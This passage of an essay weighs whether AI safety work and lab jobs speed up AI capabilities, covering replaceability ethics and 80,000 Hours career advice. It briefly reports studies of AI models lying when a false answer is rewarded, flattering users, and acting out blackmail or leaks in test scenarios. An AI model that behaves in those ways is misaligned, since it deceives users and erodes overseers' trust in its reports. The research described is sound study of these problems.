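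Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. Higher safety scores always meant safer models, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
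|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Hard science questions, meant for oversight experiments (GPQA) | 78% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
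| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

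The study is only indirect evidence about spillover, the effect of safety work on capability, because it measured how safety scores change as models become more capable. If a safety score correlates strongly with capability, someone trying to raise it may do so by making the model better at everything. But a low correlation doesn't rule out spillover, because a defence against jailbreaks may improve no exam result and still allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

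The 2024 figures are also old, and later work has mostly tested behaviour instead of knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They put a model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement, then asked it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what it took to be true. They counted a lie if the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%).

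Agents can look safe because they are incompetent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) therefore counted only cases in which a phone-using agent did something relevant to the task. Across eight models, general skill had a correlation of 0.91 with whether the agent managed a relevant action, but only 0.24 with whether that action was safe. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found that general ability was only weakly related to a model's tendency towards dangerous behaviour. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on harm avoidance.

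Correlations from a few dozen models can be unstable, though. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models, but the correlation of −0.64 vanished when they tested 18. More capable models also seemed to do worse in invented scenarios that tested for blackmail and leaks, but that correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. The results also depended on the metric. On one test, capability correlated at 0.71 with a score that credited models for spotting both safe and unsafe behaviour, but at only 0.16 with a score that counted safe cases alone. The study's measure of capability included GPQA, a test in the 2024 table that was itself built for research on oversight.

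The newer studies suggest that the next model won't automatically behave honestly or cautiously, so safety researchers still have distinct problems to work on. Only some kinds of safety work also make models more capable.

### Which safety work spills over most

Oversight methods probably spill over into capabilities the most. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't fully check, for example by having one model criticise another's answer. A company that wants to train a model on research mathematics needs the same methods, because ordinary raters can no longer tell which answer is better. Ren and colleagues present the argument that scalable oversight is simply late-stage capabilities work, and observe that people increasingly use the term for methods that improve models' mathematics. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours agrees that some oversight work is closely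 tied to capabilities but would pursue it anyway, because a complete solution to the safety problem requires it.

Plans to automate safety research carry the same risk in a stronger form. Kidd says most of the field's money and people now support building AI that speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, finds this uncomfortably close to building AI that improves itself. A system that could plan and run safety experiments could probably also plan and run experiments to make training more efficient, so the outcome would depend heavily on who controlled it and what they asked it to do.

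It is less clear whether interpretability research advances capabilities. The 2024 study left out transparency because there were no established benchmarks for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) predicts that learning how mechanisms form during training will suggest changes to the design and training of models. The survey aims to improve understanding and safeguards, but an engineer could use the same knowledge to train a stronger model more cheaply. Making a model easier to understand doesn't seem to require making it better, at least for vision models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people gave more than 15,000 responses about the features inside six vision models, and how easily they understood a model didn't correlate with its performance on any task.

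Evaluations vary in how much they contribute to capabilities. A test of whether a model sabotages its work does little to help a company make the model more intelligent. A hard programming test with automatic scoring can also serve as a training exercise, and a popular one gives labs a target to compete on. Forecasts of what larger models will be able to do may also advance capabilities. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, one respondent worried that such work would enable advances that cancelled out its safety benefits.

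Theory probably spills over least in the near term, because proofs about idealised systems rarely help anyone train a language model. It may also do little for safety. Kidd thinks the past 10 to 20 years suggest that theory alone isn't enough. Work on verification (ways to check that others are keeping an agreement about AI) also seems to carry comparatively little spillover risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers it well suited to joint work by rival countries, judging partly by how much such cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities.

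Rare safety projects may contribute more to capabilities spillover than typical ones. Suppose the average safety researcher's results speed up AI a fifth as much as a lab engineer does, or by about 16 minutes over three years. That is about an eighth of the 2.2 hours by which the researcher would advance a safety field of 3,000 people. But if one researcher in a hundred produces a result that brings AI forward by three days, this adds an average of 43 minutes per researcher, nearly three times the ordinary spillover. A researcher whose project might advance capabilities as RLHF did therefore has more reason to worry about spillover than these averages suggest.

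### What people take with them

When a safety engineer changes jobs, much of what they have learned is useful in capabilities work straight away.

| Learned in a safety engineering post | Value in capabilities work |
|---|---|
| Running training jobs on many chips | High; the machines and faults are the same |
| Working in a large codebase | High in the same company, less at first elsewhere |
| Building tools that launch, record and compare experiments | High |
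| Collecting feedback and training reward models | High, since labs use both in their products |
| Building tests for sabotage or hidden aims | Mixed; the software is useful, the questions less so |
| Knowing how AI systems could cause a catastrophe | Low |
| Arguing that a system is safe enough to release | Low, except where regulators or customers ask for it |

Anthropic's hiring criteria for its alignment team put engineering experience ahead of safety knowledge, which suggests that such a team mostly needs general skill. That skill transfers to capabilities work most easily inside a lab. An engineer who moves from the safety team to pretraining keeps the same tools and colleagues and roughly the same pay, and a manager under pressure to finish a model may ask for the move. An engineer at a government institute would have to apply for a new job and would know less about the lab's internal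 systems.

Part of the OpenAI safety team went on to apply RLHF to products. Geoffrey Irving, who had built up the language-model team, left for DeepMind, and Christiano left to work on theory. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager in 2017, now runs Anthropic. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the stronger case against the early safety effort was that it got safety-minded people involved in training language models, and that RLHF itself mattered less.

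There is little systematic data on where people end up working. About 89 past MATS fellows, a fifth of the total, have not gone on to permanent work in AI safety. At most that many went directly into capabilities work, since some of the 89 presumably returned to university or left AI. The figure doesn't cover later moves, though, and a safety job at a lab can involve a lot of product work.

Even a perfect count of people who move to capabilities would not measure spillover, because some of them would have done capabilities work anyway. Suppose a physics graduate has a 2% chance of going into capabilities work if they stay in physics and 15% if they do a safety fellowship. The fellowship adds 0.13 of a capabilities worker on average. If the same fellowship lowers a software engineer's chance from 60% to 20%, it removes 0.4. Training outsiders therefore risks more spillover than recruiting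 people who already have lab offers.

### Learning at a lab and leaving later

Skills learned in lab jobs can also help safety work. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours thinks the training junior people get in a technical job at a lab probably does more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. The same expert excludes some senior jobs, such as raising money for a lab or building excitement about its results, because they speed up AI a lot and teach little that safety projects need.

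In a 2019 conversation with Robert Wiblin, reproduced in Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (2019), Christiano defended taking a general AI job with the intention of moving to safety work later. He distinguished work that affects when AI arrives from work that affects how well it turns out. He thought the average AI job only speeds everything up, which he considered roughly neutral in the long run, so even a moderate chance of doing safety work later could justify taking one. Rob Bensinger, who posted the transcript, disagreed that this effect is neutral and said he would regard faster progress across the board as bad news.

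Wiblin raised the further problem that people tend to stay in whatever they are doing and convince themselves that it is useful. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer might do 1 unit of harm a year in capabilities work and 3 units of good a year in safety, or 5 after three years of learning at a lab. Over 13 years, going straight into safety would do 39 units of good. Three years at the lab followed by ten in safety would do a net 47 units of good, but staying at the lab throughout would do 13 units of harm. The lab route is then better only if the engineer has at least an 87% chance of leaving on schedule.

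If the engineer can't get a safety post and would otherwise do unrelated work worth nothing, a 22% chance is enough. Wiblin was talking about people in this second position, and his argument is much weaker for someone who has a safety offer.

A change of views can undo the plan without the person noticing. One of the anonymous experts describes someone who joins a lab to learn, makes friends among AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. This person ends up thinking the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another expert has noticed that people at labs tend to expect that making AI safe will be fairly easy. This must be partly selection, since people who expect safety to be easy have less reason to avoid lab jobs. Some may also have learned something true from seeing the systems up close. To guard against losing concern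 without good reason, the first expert recommends keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read about the risks.

Money makes leaving harder even if a person's views stay the same. An engineer on the £250,000 minimum at Anthropic's London office would take a pay cut of at least 62% to move to the AI Security Institute at the expected level, before counting lost equity. Someone who took on a mortgage to match the lab salary may not be able to afford that cut. Equity also gives both engineers and safety staff a personal stake in the company's growth. A third expert advises people to avoid financial or psychological positions that would make switching too hard, and to keep checking that they could still switch.

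### Whether research spills over less than engineering

Safety research can feed capabilities as well as engineering can, although the case against lab work treats research as the safer choice. Engineering skills do transfer easily, because a lab can use a safety engineer's experience almost anywhere. But research results can also speed up AI. RLHF came from safety research, and Christiano estimates that his own work on it and on early language models sped up AI far more than an average engineer does. A published idea can spread further than an engineer's skills because every company can use it at once, while an engineer can work at only one company at a time. Researchers' skills transfer too. Because AI agents are still weak at choosing goals, someone who has learned to choose good experiments in safety research would be valuable to a capabilities team.

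The decision to publish therefore matters, but secrecy has drawbacks too. One of 80,000 Hours' experts says of capabilities advances, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Another would accept some capabilities research if a careful team kept it private, but warns that teams which promise secrecy tend to publish revealing hints first and stop too late. But a safety method that stays private protects only one company's models. Publication also does not always spread a method quickly. OpenAI had been publishing on RLHF for years before most competitors built their own systems, and many did so only after ChatGPT showed its commercial value.

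The team can matter more than the employer. The expert who urged talented people to choose safety over capabilities thinks that some companies with a bad reputation have teams doing helpful safety work, while some that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up AI. Another expert says you can't tell much about whether a project is good or bad from the label "capabilities", and would ask whether the project removes an obstacle to human-level AI, whether it encourages others to invest, and how the team will use and disclose the results. An applicant can ask the team the last question in an interview, and also ask where its former members work now.

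Two engineers with the same safety title at the same lab can affect capabilities differently. One might build a test that reveals when a model hides its mistakes, while the other might build a filter that makes a model safe enough to sell. If the lab would have held the model back without the filter, the second engineer has brought forward its release and the revenue that pays for the next model. If the lab would have released the model anyway, the filter mostly prevents harm.

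## Whether "someone else would do it anyway" excuses harmful work

Suppose a job at an AI lab does harm on balance, and the lab will fill it even if one applicant turns it down. Some people conclude that the applicant may as well take it, since the harm will happen anyway. Others think people are responsible for the harmful work they do, even if someone else would have done it. Philosophers have long argued about this excuse, mostly with examples from weapons, oil and finance.

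### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found 80,000 Hours, defended a version of the excuse for people who give away much of their pay. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he argues that donating from a well-paid but morally controversial job is often ethically better than donating from a harmless job that pays less. He counts work for oil and arms companies and some financial speculation as controversial. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

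The obvious objection is that nobody may harm some people to help others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five. MacAskill replies that the comparison fails if taking the job leaves nobody worse off. He gives the example of an altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, but if she declines the job, her replacement will probably cause at least as many. By accepting and donating, she makes some people better off and nobody worse off, so even the people whom climate change hurts most would want her to accept. MacAskill compares her to Jim, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and will free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Even Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought Jim should probably shoot.

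In other jobs, who gets hurt depends on who does the work. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from her replacement, so she harms some people her replacement would not have. MacAskill thinks the job can still be justified if she does not intend the harm. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, the good done by her donations must far outweigh the harm done by her trades. He cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

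A lab engineer often can't meet the easier of these conditions. The earlier estimate that an average engineer brings powerful AI forward by 1.3 hours already accounts for replacement. If it is roughly right, and if speeding up AI is harmful, the engineer makes everyone slightly less safe, and the good they do has to outweigh that harm by a wide margin. An engineer who keeps the whole salary has no donations to count toward that good.

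MacAskill also answers an objection about integrity. Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job, but Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this, but says many job-seekers have no deep commitment against the industry they would enter. Others oppose it only because of its effects, and if taking the job would improve those effects, they should revise their opposition. Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist family firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

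The engineer in London resembles George more than most applicants do, because worry about AI is what makes the choice hard. If they are committed to reducing the risk, MacAskill's answer works, and they should do whatever reduces it most. But his answer doesn't address their reason for refusing if they are committed to not building dangerous systems themselves.

### Whether the argument has a limit

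MacAskill gives two practical reasons for excluding reprehensible careers. A morally sensitive person would find such work very hard to do, and it would give this kind of philanthropy a bad name. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on its practical ethics blog, rejects both reasons. People who do terrible things often think well of themselves, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built schools and health centres. Reputation is also a poor guide, since bankers were unpopular after the 2008 financial crisis, while some people in Mexico and Colombia admire drug dealers. The post argues that without a separate moral test, replaceability could justify any job.

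The post deliberately leaves aside MacAskill's reasons about harm and integrity, but his answer to the harm objection doesn't set a clear limit either. Suppose a hit man shoots someone whom another hit man would have shot the same day, and gives the fee to charity. The victim is no worse off and others are better off, as in the petrochemical case. To condemn the hit man, MacAskill has to say that some acts are wrong even if they leave nobody worse off, and then explain why the controversial jobs don't involve such acts.

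In a comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, while controversial careers do harm only indirectly, so replaceability can count in their favour. The post's author replies with an example in which ten hit men each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill, but the ten doses together are fatal.

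Most lab engineering is merely controversial by Chappell's test, because shortening a training step doesn't violate anyone's rights. It resembles the poisoning in that many people each contribute a little to a possible disaster, but the engineers, unlike the poisoners, don't intend anyone's death. The work is harder to classify as merely controversial for an engineer who thinks that labs are imposing a serious risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

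### Glover on making no difference

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) is the classic treatment of this excuse. Its main example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody in their country developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because another scientist otherwise would. Glover points out that a hired killer could offer the same excuse, since somebody can always be found to do that job too.

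Many moral theories reject the excuse outright, because they judge actions as well as outcomes. On these views it is worse to kill someone than to let another person kill them, even if the victim dies either way. Glover names one such view after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person can refuse to take part in lies, even though they may be unable to keep lies out of the world.

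Glover doesn't accept this principle. He is a consequentialist, so he judges acts by their results, and he objects that when someone refuses to do harm, other people often suffer as a result. If Jim refused to shoot for the sake of his own integrity, nineteen more people would die. Glover suspects that we admire the character of people who refuse and wrongly infer that refusing was right.

Glover still thinks the scientist's excuse usually fails, because it ignores side effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not do. Refusing on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive colleagues for years, and may become less honest elsewhere. Glover admits these points don't always settle the matter,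 and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might be justified in accepting the job.

An engineer with a good safety offer has useful work available outside the lab, so a consequentialist like Glover and someone who refuses harmful work on principle may both recommend the safety job. They are more likely to disagree about an engineer whose only alternative to the lab is unrelated work, and who would give most of a lab salary to safety groups.

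### A thousand replaceable engineers

People often answer this excuse by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover thinks the question adds little, because a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. If everyone with the right skills took a harmful job that an equally able person would otherwise have taken, the result would be the same as if they had all refused. Adding up what each person changes is more useful.

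Suppose a thousand safety-minded engineers have lab offers, and each would bring powerful AI forward by 1.3 hours over three years. Each reasons that somebody else would probably do the work and that an hour or so in three years is negligible, so they all accept. Together they bring powerful AI forward by about 1,300 hours, or 54 days. (Diminishing returns to labour reduce this slightly, to the seven weeks given earlier.) Under the invented figure used earlier for the value of preparation time, the expected loss from their combined decisions is about 12 million lives.

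The estimate of 1.3 hours for one person was correct, but it was a mistake to round it down to zero. The group's effect of 54 days is a thousand times 1.3 hours, so an engineer who counts 1.3 hours has already counted their part and shouldn't also take the blame for all 54 days.

Glover illustrates the same mistake with a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

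Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a proof against this kind of rounding. A thousand people can each turn up a pain machine by one level. Level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any level from the next. Suppose one lottery picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and a second picks from 1 to 1,000. The second is equivalent to running the first and then turning the machine up one level. So if no single step makes the victim worse off, switching to the second lottery should be harmless. But both lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999, and the second replaces a one in a thousand chance of no pain with an equal chance of the worst pain. The second lottery is plainly worse, so the argument that each step is harmless must fail.

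Elga's proof counters engineers' claim that an hour is too short to matter, but not the claim that a substitute would contribute the same hour. Engineers who make the second claim should count the difference they make after allowing for the substitute, which is not always an equal share of the total. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines four people who can save a hundred trapped miners. If one leaves to save ten other people, a fifth rescuer will step in. That person's equal share for staying is 25 miners, but they should leave because the miners will survive anyway, so replaceability is a good reason to do something else in this case.

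Employers may also respond in jumps, but the average effect stays the same, as with the wage changes discussed earlier. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so its expected effect is one chicken.

### What remains after the correction

Individual effects don't always add up to the group's effect. Suppose the lab makes 1,000 offers and has 600 equally good people on a waiting list. If one person declines, the lab loses nothing, but if all 1,000 decline, it ends up 400 short. An engineer who thinks that any number of the others, from none to all 999, is equally likely to decline should estimate a 40% chance that declining would leave the lab with one fewer worker. Across 1,000 engineers, those expected losses of 0.4 workers add up to 400. But if each engineer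 knows that nearly everyone else will accept, each is right to estimate zero, even though together they give the lab 400 workers it could not have replaced.

Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* discusses a similar case devised by the philosopher Mark Budolfson. A man prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that buying a shirt won't affect production. Hedden accepts that detailed knowledge can lower an individual's expected effect, but argues that people rarely know where the thresholds are, and that small changes in profit can affect later investment. Lab applicants rarely know how long the waiting list is either, and a lab that uses up its reserve candidates this year may struggle to hire next year.

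Parfit argues that even an act with no individual effect can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither person makes a difference, but both clearly act wrongly. He also thinks people should ask whether they could persuade the group to act better. The engineers could promise to decline the job if at least 700 of them make the same promise. If 700 joined, the lab would be 100 workers short, and if too few joined, nobody would have given up a job for nothing.

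People may also make the same choice without agreeing to. Hofstadter (1985) describes a contest in which twenty people can each reply to claim a billion dollars, but win only if no one else replies. Each sees that they can't win without replying, so if they all reason alike, they all reply and get nothing. Fifty engineers who read the same career advice and have the same worries may likewise reach the same decision. If one of them treats the decision as a rule for all fifty, the effect at stake is 65 hours instead of 1.3. Philosophers disagree about whether a person should count other people's choices that their own decision predicts but doesn't cause.

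A refusal can also influence other people directly. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less", and he describes spirals in which each act makes the next more likely. If each engineer who refuses leads 0.2 others to refuse on average, and they influence others at the same rate, one refusal leads to a total of 1.25, including the first. At a rate of 0.5, the total is two. This only works if people hear about the refusal and the reason for it. If an engineer declines with a polite email about timing, the lab will probably learn nothing from it.

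### The cost of staying out

Refusing also has a downside if the replacement cares less about safety. On the earlier figures, an engineer inside the lab seems to need little influence to make up the difference. An engineer who speeds up AI by 1.3 hours would offset that with a 0.8% chance of winning an extra week of safety testing for a dangerous model. This assumes that an hour of testing is worth as much as any other hour of preparation and that the replacement would not have tried to win the extra week. The arithmetic for groups applies here too. If a thousand worried engineers stay away, a lab the size of Anthropic may lose nearly a fifth of the potential staff who would have supported a delay.

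How much a replacement's values matter depends on the job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes a new job that will involve helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude. Someone with different values might do that job very differently. An engineer who fixes network faults makes fewer decisions in which concern for safety changes the outcome, and would need another way to influence the company.

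*The moral problem of worse actors* (2014) discusses several worries about doing something bad to keep out somebody worse: it is hard to be sure what the other person would do, the reasoning may encourage would-be bad actors, and some acts may be wrong whoever would otherwise do them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises another problem. If every company mistreats digital copies of human brains because it fears falling behind the others, together they create the competition they fear. That problem doesn't arise with a rival that would race ahead whatever the careful companies did.

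Engineers who join a lab to keep out someone careless may also misjudge who would otherwise get the job. If 30% of the other suitable candidates share their concerns and would push for testing just as hard, an engineer's advantage over the average replacement shrinks by 30%. The engineer would then need a 1.1% chance of winning that extra week, rather than 0.8%.

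## How career advisers have weighed the two arguments

Most of the published advice on this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, and it has changed a lot. In its early years, the organisation warned people that somebody else would do their job if they didn't. It now tells readers that AI safety needs many more people and advises them to avoid most non-safety jobs at frontier labs. Some advisers think the organisation is still too friendly to the labs, while others think it worries too much.

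### From replaceability to scarcity

By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought its account of replaceability had sometimes been misleadingly simple. It had suggested that people could measure their direct impact just by comparing themselves with whoever would otherwise take the job, and that they would usually find it was almost zero. It had also used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs, as MacAskill did at greater length in 2013. It now rejected both uses because they left out the other effects in the formula for a single post. It added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do harmful work too.

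The organisation apologised for correcting the mistake too slowly. Its staff knew that people were misusing the idea, but the correction's author wanted to write a full new analysis first and struggled to find time. Meanwhile, the simple version may have put some readers off jobs at effective organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

People who count only their direct impact overestimate what they add, and the mistake was tempting because the simple version of replaceability corrects this. But subtracting all of a substitute's work can be an even bigger error. In the earlier example of a safety post, someone who had never heard of replaceability would overestimate the effect of accepting by 3.6 units, while someone who compared themselves only with the next candidate would underestimate it by 4.4. 80,000 Hours concluded that it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea.

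It told people to ask instead whether a job builds career capital and suits them well, and whether the organisation does valuable work. It also thought that someone who suits a job well is probably not very replaceable. That is doubtful, because ten other people might suit the job equally well.

Three years later the organisation was encouraging people to fill posts it thought had too few candidates. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, presented two engineers who had left doctoral programmes for jobs in machine learning. Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team after six weeks of preparation, reading one or two papers a day from a list of 50 and reproducing the results of a few. Catherine Olsson had worked at OpenAI and then moved to the research group Google Brain. Both thought others could take the same route, and Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide for them.

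When Wiblin asked what OpenAI would have done without him, Ziegler thought the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least the next six months, and that people with their own research ideas were probably even harder to replace. If he stayed for three years, and a substitute would have arrived after exactly six months, *p* would be 0.83. So a post can be hard to fill now even if the person who takes it is fairly replaceable over several years. Ziegler also expected the shortage to ease as the team reached more candidates. The more people followed Olsson's guide, the more candidates there would be, and the easier each of them would be to replace.

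Ziegler described how people compared pairs of clips to teach a simulated leg to do a backflip, and how his team was extending the method to language. This was an early form of RLHF, four years before ChatGPT. The episode therefore steered programmers towards the safety project that has since become the standard example of spillover.

Wiblin also asked whether a person who cares about safety does much good in an ordinary capabilities job. Ziegler thought such people helped a little, because a safety team achieves more when its colleagues respect it, but that working on safety directly was much more valuable. Olsson, however, thought that joining an organisation and caring about a problem was not a plan, and that people who hope to change a company's decisions should first learn what makes organisations decide well or badly.

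In its 2022 review of software engineering, 80,000 Hours reported a shortage of engineers at the cutting edge of AI safety, and the experts it consulted expected the shortage to last for many years. 80,000 Hours also said applicants did not need a background in machine learning. Andy Jones of Anthropic, who had publicly called for engineers the year before, helped with the review.

In 2015 the organisation still regarded replaceability as a modest argument for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. In 2022, because of scarcity, it thought that even engineers who earned seven figures might do more good by working on a problem directly. It mentioned an argument by Chris Olah of Anthropic that Anthropic's systems researcher could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. For an organisation that spends tens of millions of dollars a year, a gain of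 that size is worth millions.

The 2022 review gave spillover much less attention. 80,000 Hours warned that engineers might accidentally increase the risk by speeding up the whole field, but it was unsure which projects they should avoid. Its experts expected most non-safety projects to be harmless. It listed OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research as top AI safety labs. It also encouraged engineers to make experiments on very large networks more efficient, because each could cost millions of dollars. A year later it advised people to be wary of jobs that make very large models more efficient to train, although those jobs require much the same skills.

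### Eleven answers to one question

Before it published advice on lab jobs, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and it printed their answers in full without names. Earlier sections have used many of their arguments one at a time. Taken together, the answers fall roughly into four groups:

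| Position on roles that advance capabilities | Experts | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid them, with narrow exceptions | 3 | Safety research is far behind and needs the time |
| Be sceptical by default | 1 | Little time is left, but a big enough payoff elsewhere can justify some work |
| It depends on the work or the person | 3 | The effects point both ways, and some safety work also advances capabilities |
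| Often worth taking | 4 | One person's effect is small, while skills and influence inside labs matter more |

80,000 Hours chose people it knew had a range of views, and half of them did not answer, so these numbers are not a representative poll.

The experts disagreed most about how much it matters to lose time for safety research. The three who opposed such work thought that each month by which powerful AI arrives sooner is a month of safety research lost for good. The expert who compared one researcher with the 6,000 authors at a conference thought that losing time early does little harm. Another wished that labs would slow down, but still thought an early-career person should probably take a technical job at one if it suited them. That expert said the answer would probably change if a month of extra capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of extra safety progress did good.

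The experts also disagree about what makes AI go well. One believes the outcome depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build powerful AI can deal with each other honestly and agree on rules. On this view, a capabilities job is worth taking if the person can, without deceiving anyone, reduce by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that another would turn on it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small. This expert advises people who can't judge whether they have such an effect to stay out of capabilities research. The conference expert thinks much of the good safety researchers do comes from their influence on colleagues and not from their research, so it is useful to have worried people throughout the field.

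The experts also disagreed about how seniority matters. One would approve of taking a junior capabilities job as training if the person keeps friends who worry about AI, but would approve of taking a job to lobby from the inside only if it is very senior. Another tells students not to worry, since most student projects have hardly any effect on anything. An engineer with several years' experience, like the one in London, has less reason than a new graduate to take a lab job as training.

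None of the eleven based their case on the lab hiring someone else instead. Those who thought one engineer matters little pointed to the size of the field or the billions of dollars already driving it. This argument differs from replaceability because it implies that the harm is small even if the lab could not find a substitute. But it has the weakness described earlier, that many small effects add up when many people follow the same advice.

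### The review of lab jobs

80,000 Hours published its review of working at a leading AI lab in June 2023, and its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". The organisation thought that faster progress on capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind. It told people to avoid only certain positions, including marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and making large models more efficient to train, unless they felt very good about the lab.

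Over the following year, events at OpenAI gave readers reasons to trust labs less. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff then resigned, reportedly in part because OpenAI had not given their team the fifth of its computing power that it had publicly promised. OpenAI had also financially pressured departing employees to promise not to criticise it.

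80,000 Hours described all of this when it substantially revised the review in August 2024. The verdict was still "it's complicated", but the detailed advice was stricter. It now recommended four kinds of lab job:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing and carrying out company policies for releasing models safely
- information security, such as protecting a model from theft

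It advised people to avoid the great majority of other jobs, from model training to design and human resources, unless they trusted the company's leaders and structure enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It allowed some exceptions, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft does good even at a careless company, but that working in communications there does not.

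In 2023, 80,000 Hours also counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety among the main advantages of working there. In 2024 it said that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, though it could be a bonus. 80,000 Hours would have encouraged the engineer in London to apply to Anthropic in 2022, when it treated the company as a safety lab. By 2024 it would have warned against the pretraining job unless the engineer had great confidence in the company. It would also have listed the AI Security Institute among the top alternatives, and pointed out that government bodies struggle to recruit because they can't match the companies' pay.

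80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is a good reason to seek a second opinion on the advice's comparisons between companies, as 80,000 Hours itself encourages, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. The revised advice is harsher on labs than the original.

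### Three replies to "I am replaceable"

The 2023 version had no section on replaceability. The revision added one, because 80,000 Hours had heard people argue that so many others apply to AI companies that their own slightly harmful work would make no difference. It gives three replies:

1. An offer is a reason to think the applicant will do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful.
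2. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more person means more work gets done. In any case, replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.
3. If the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives a strong reason not to do it, even if someone else will.

The first reply is right about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. In the earlier example with noisy interviews, the runner-up would have done the job better about 45 times in 100. The third reply doesn't depend on hiring, so it still applies to an engineer whom the lab could replace the same day, but it won't persuade someone who judges jobs only by their results.

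The second reply is the most important. High pay is decent evidence that good engineers are scarce, but fast hiring is weaker evidence, because a company that takes on hundreds of people a month is evidently finding people it considers good enough. Even a company that is short of talent can end up with less than one extra worker for each person who joins the field. If its demand for workers hardly responds to pay, as the labs' spending suggests, the net addition may be less than half a worker. That is still a real effect, so 80,000 Hours is right to reject the claim that the applicant makes no difference.

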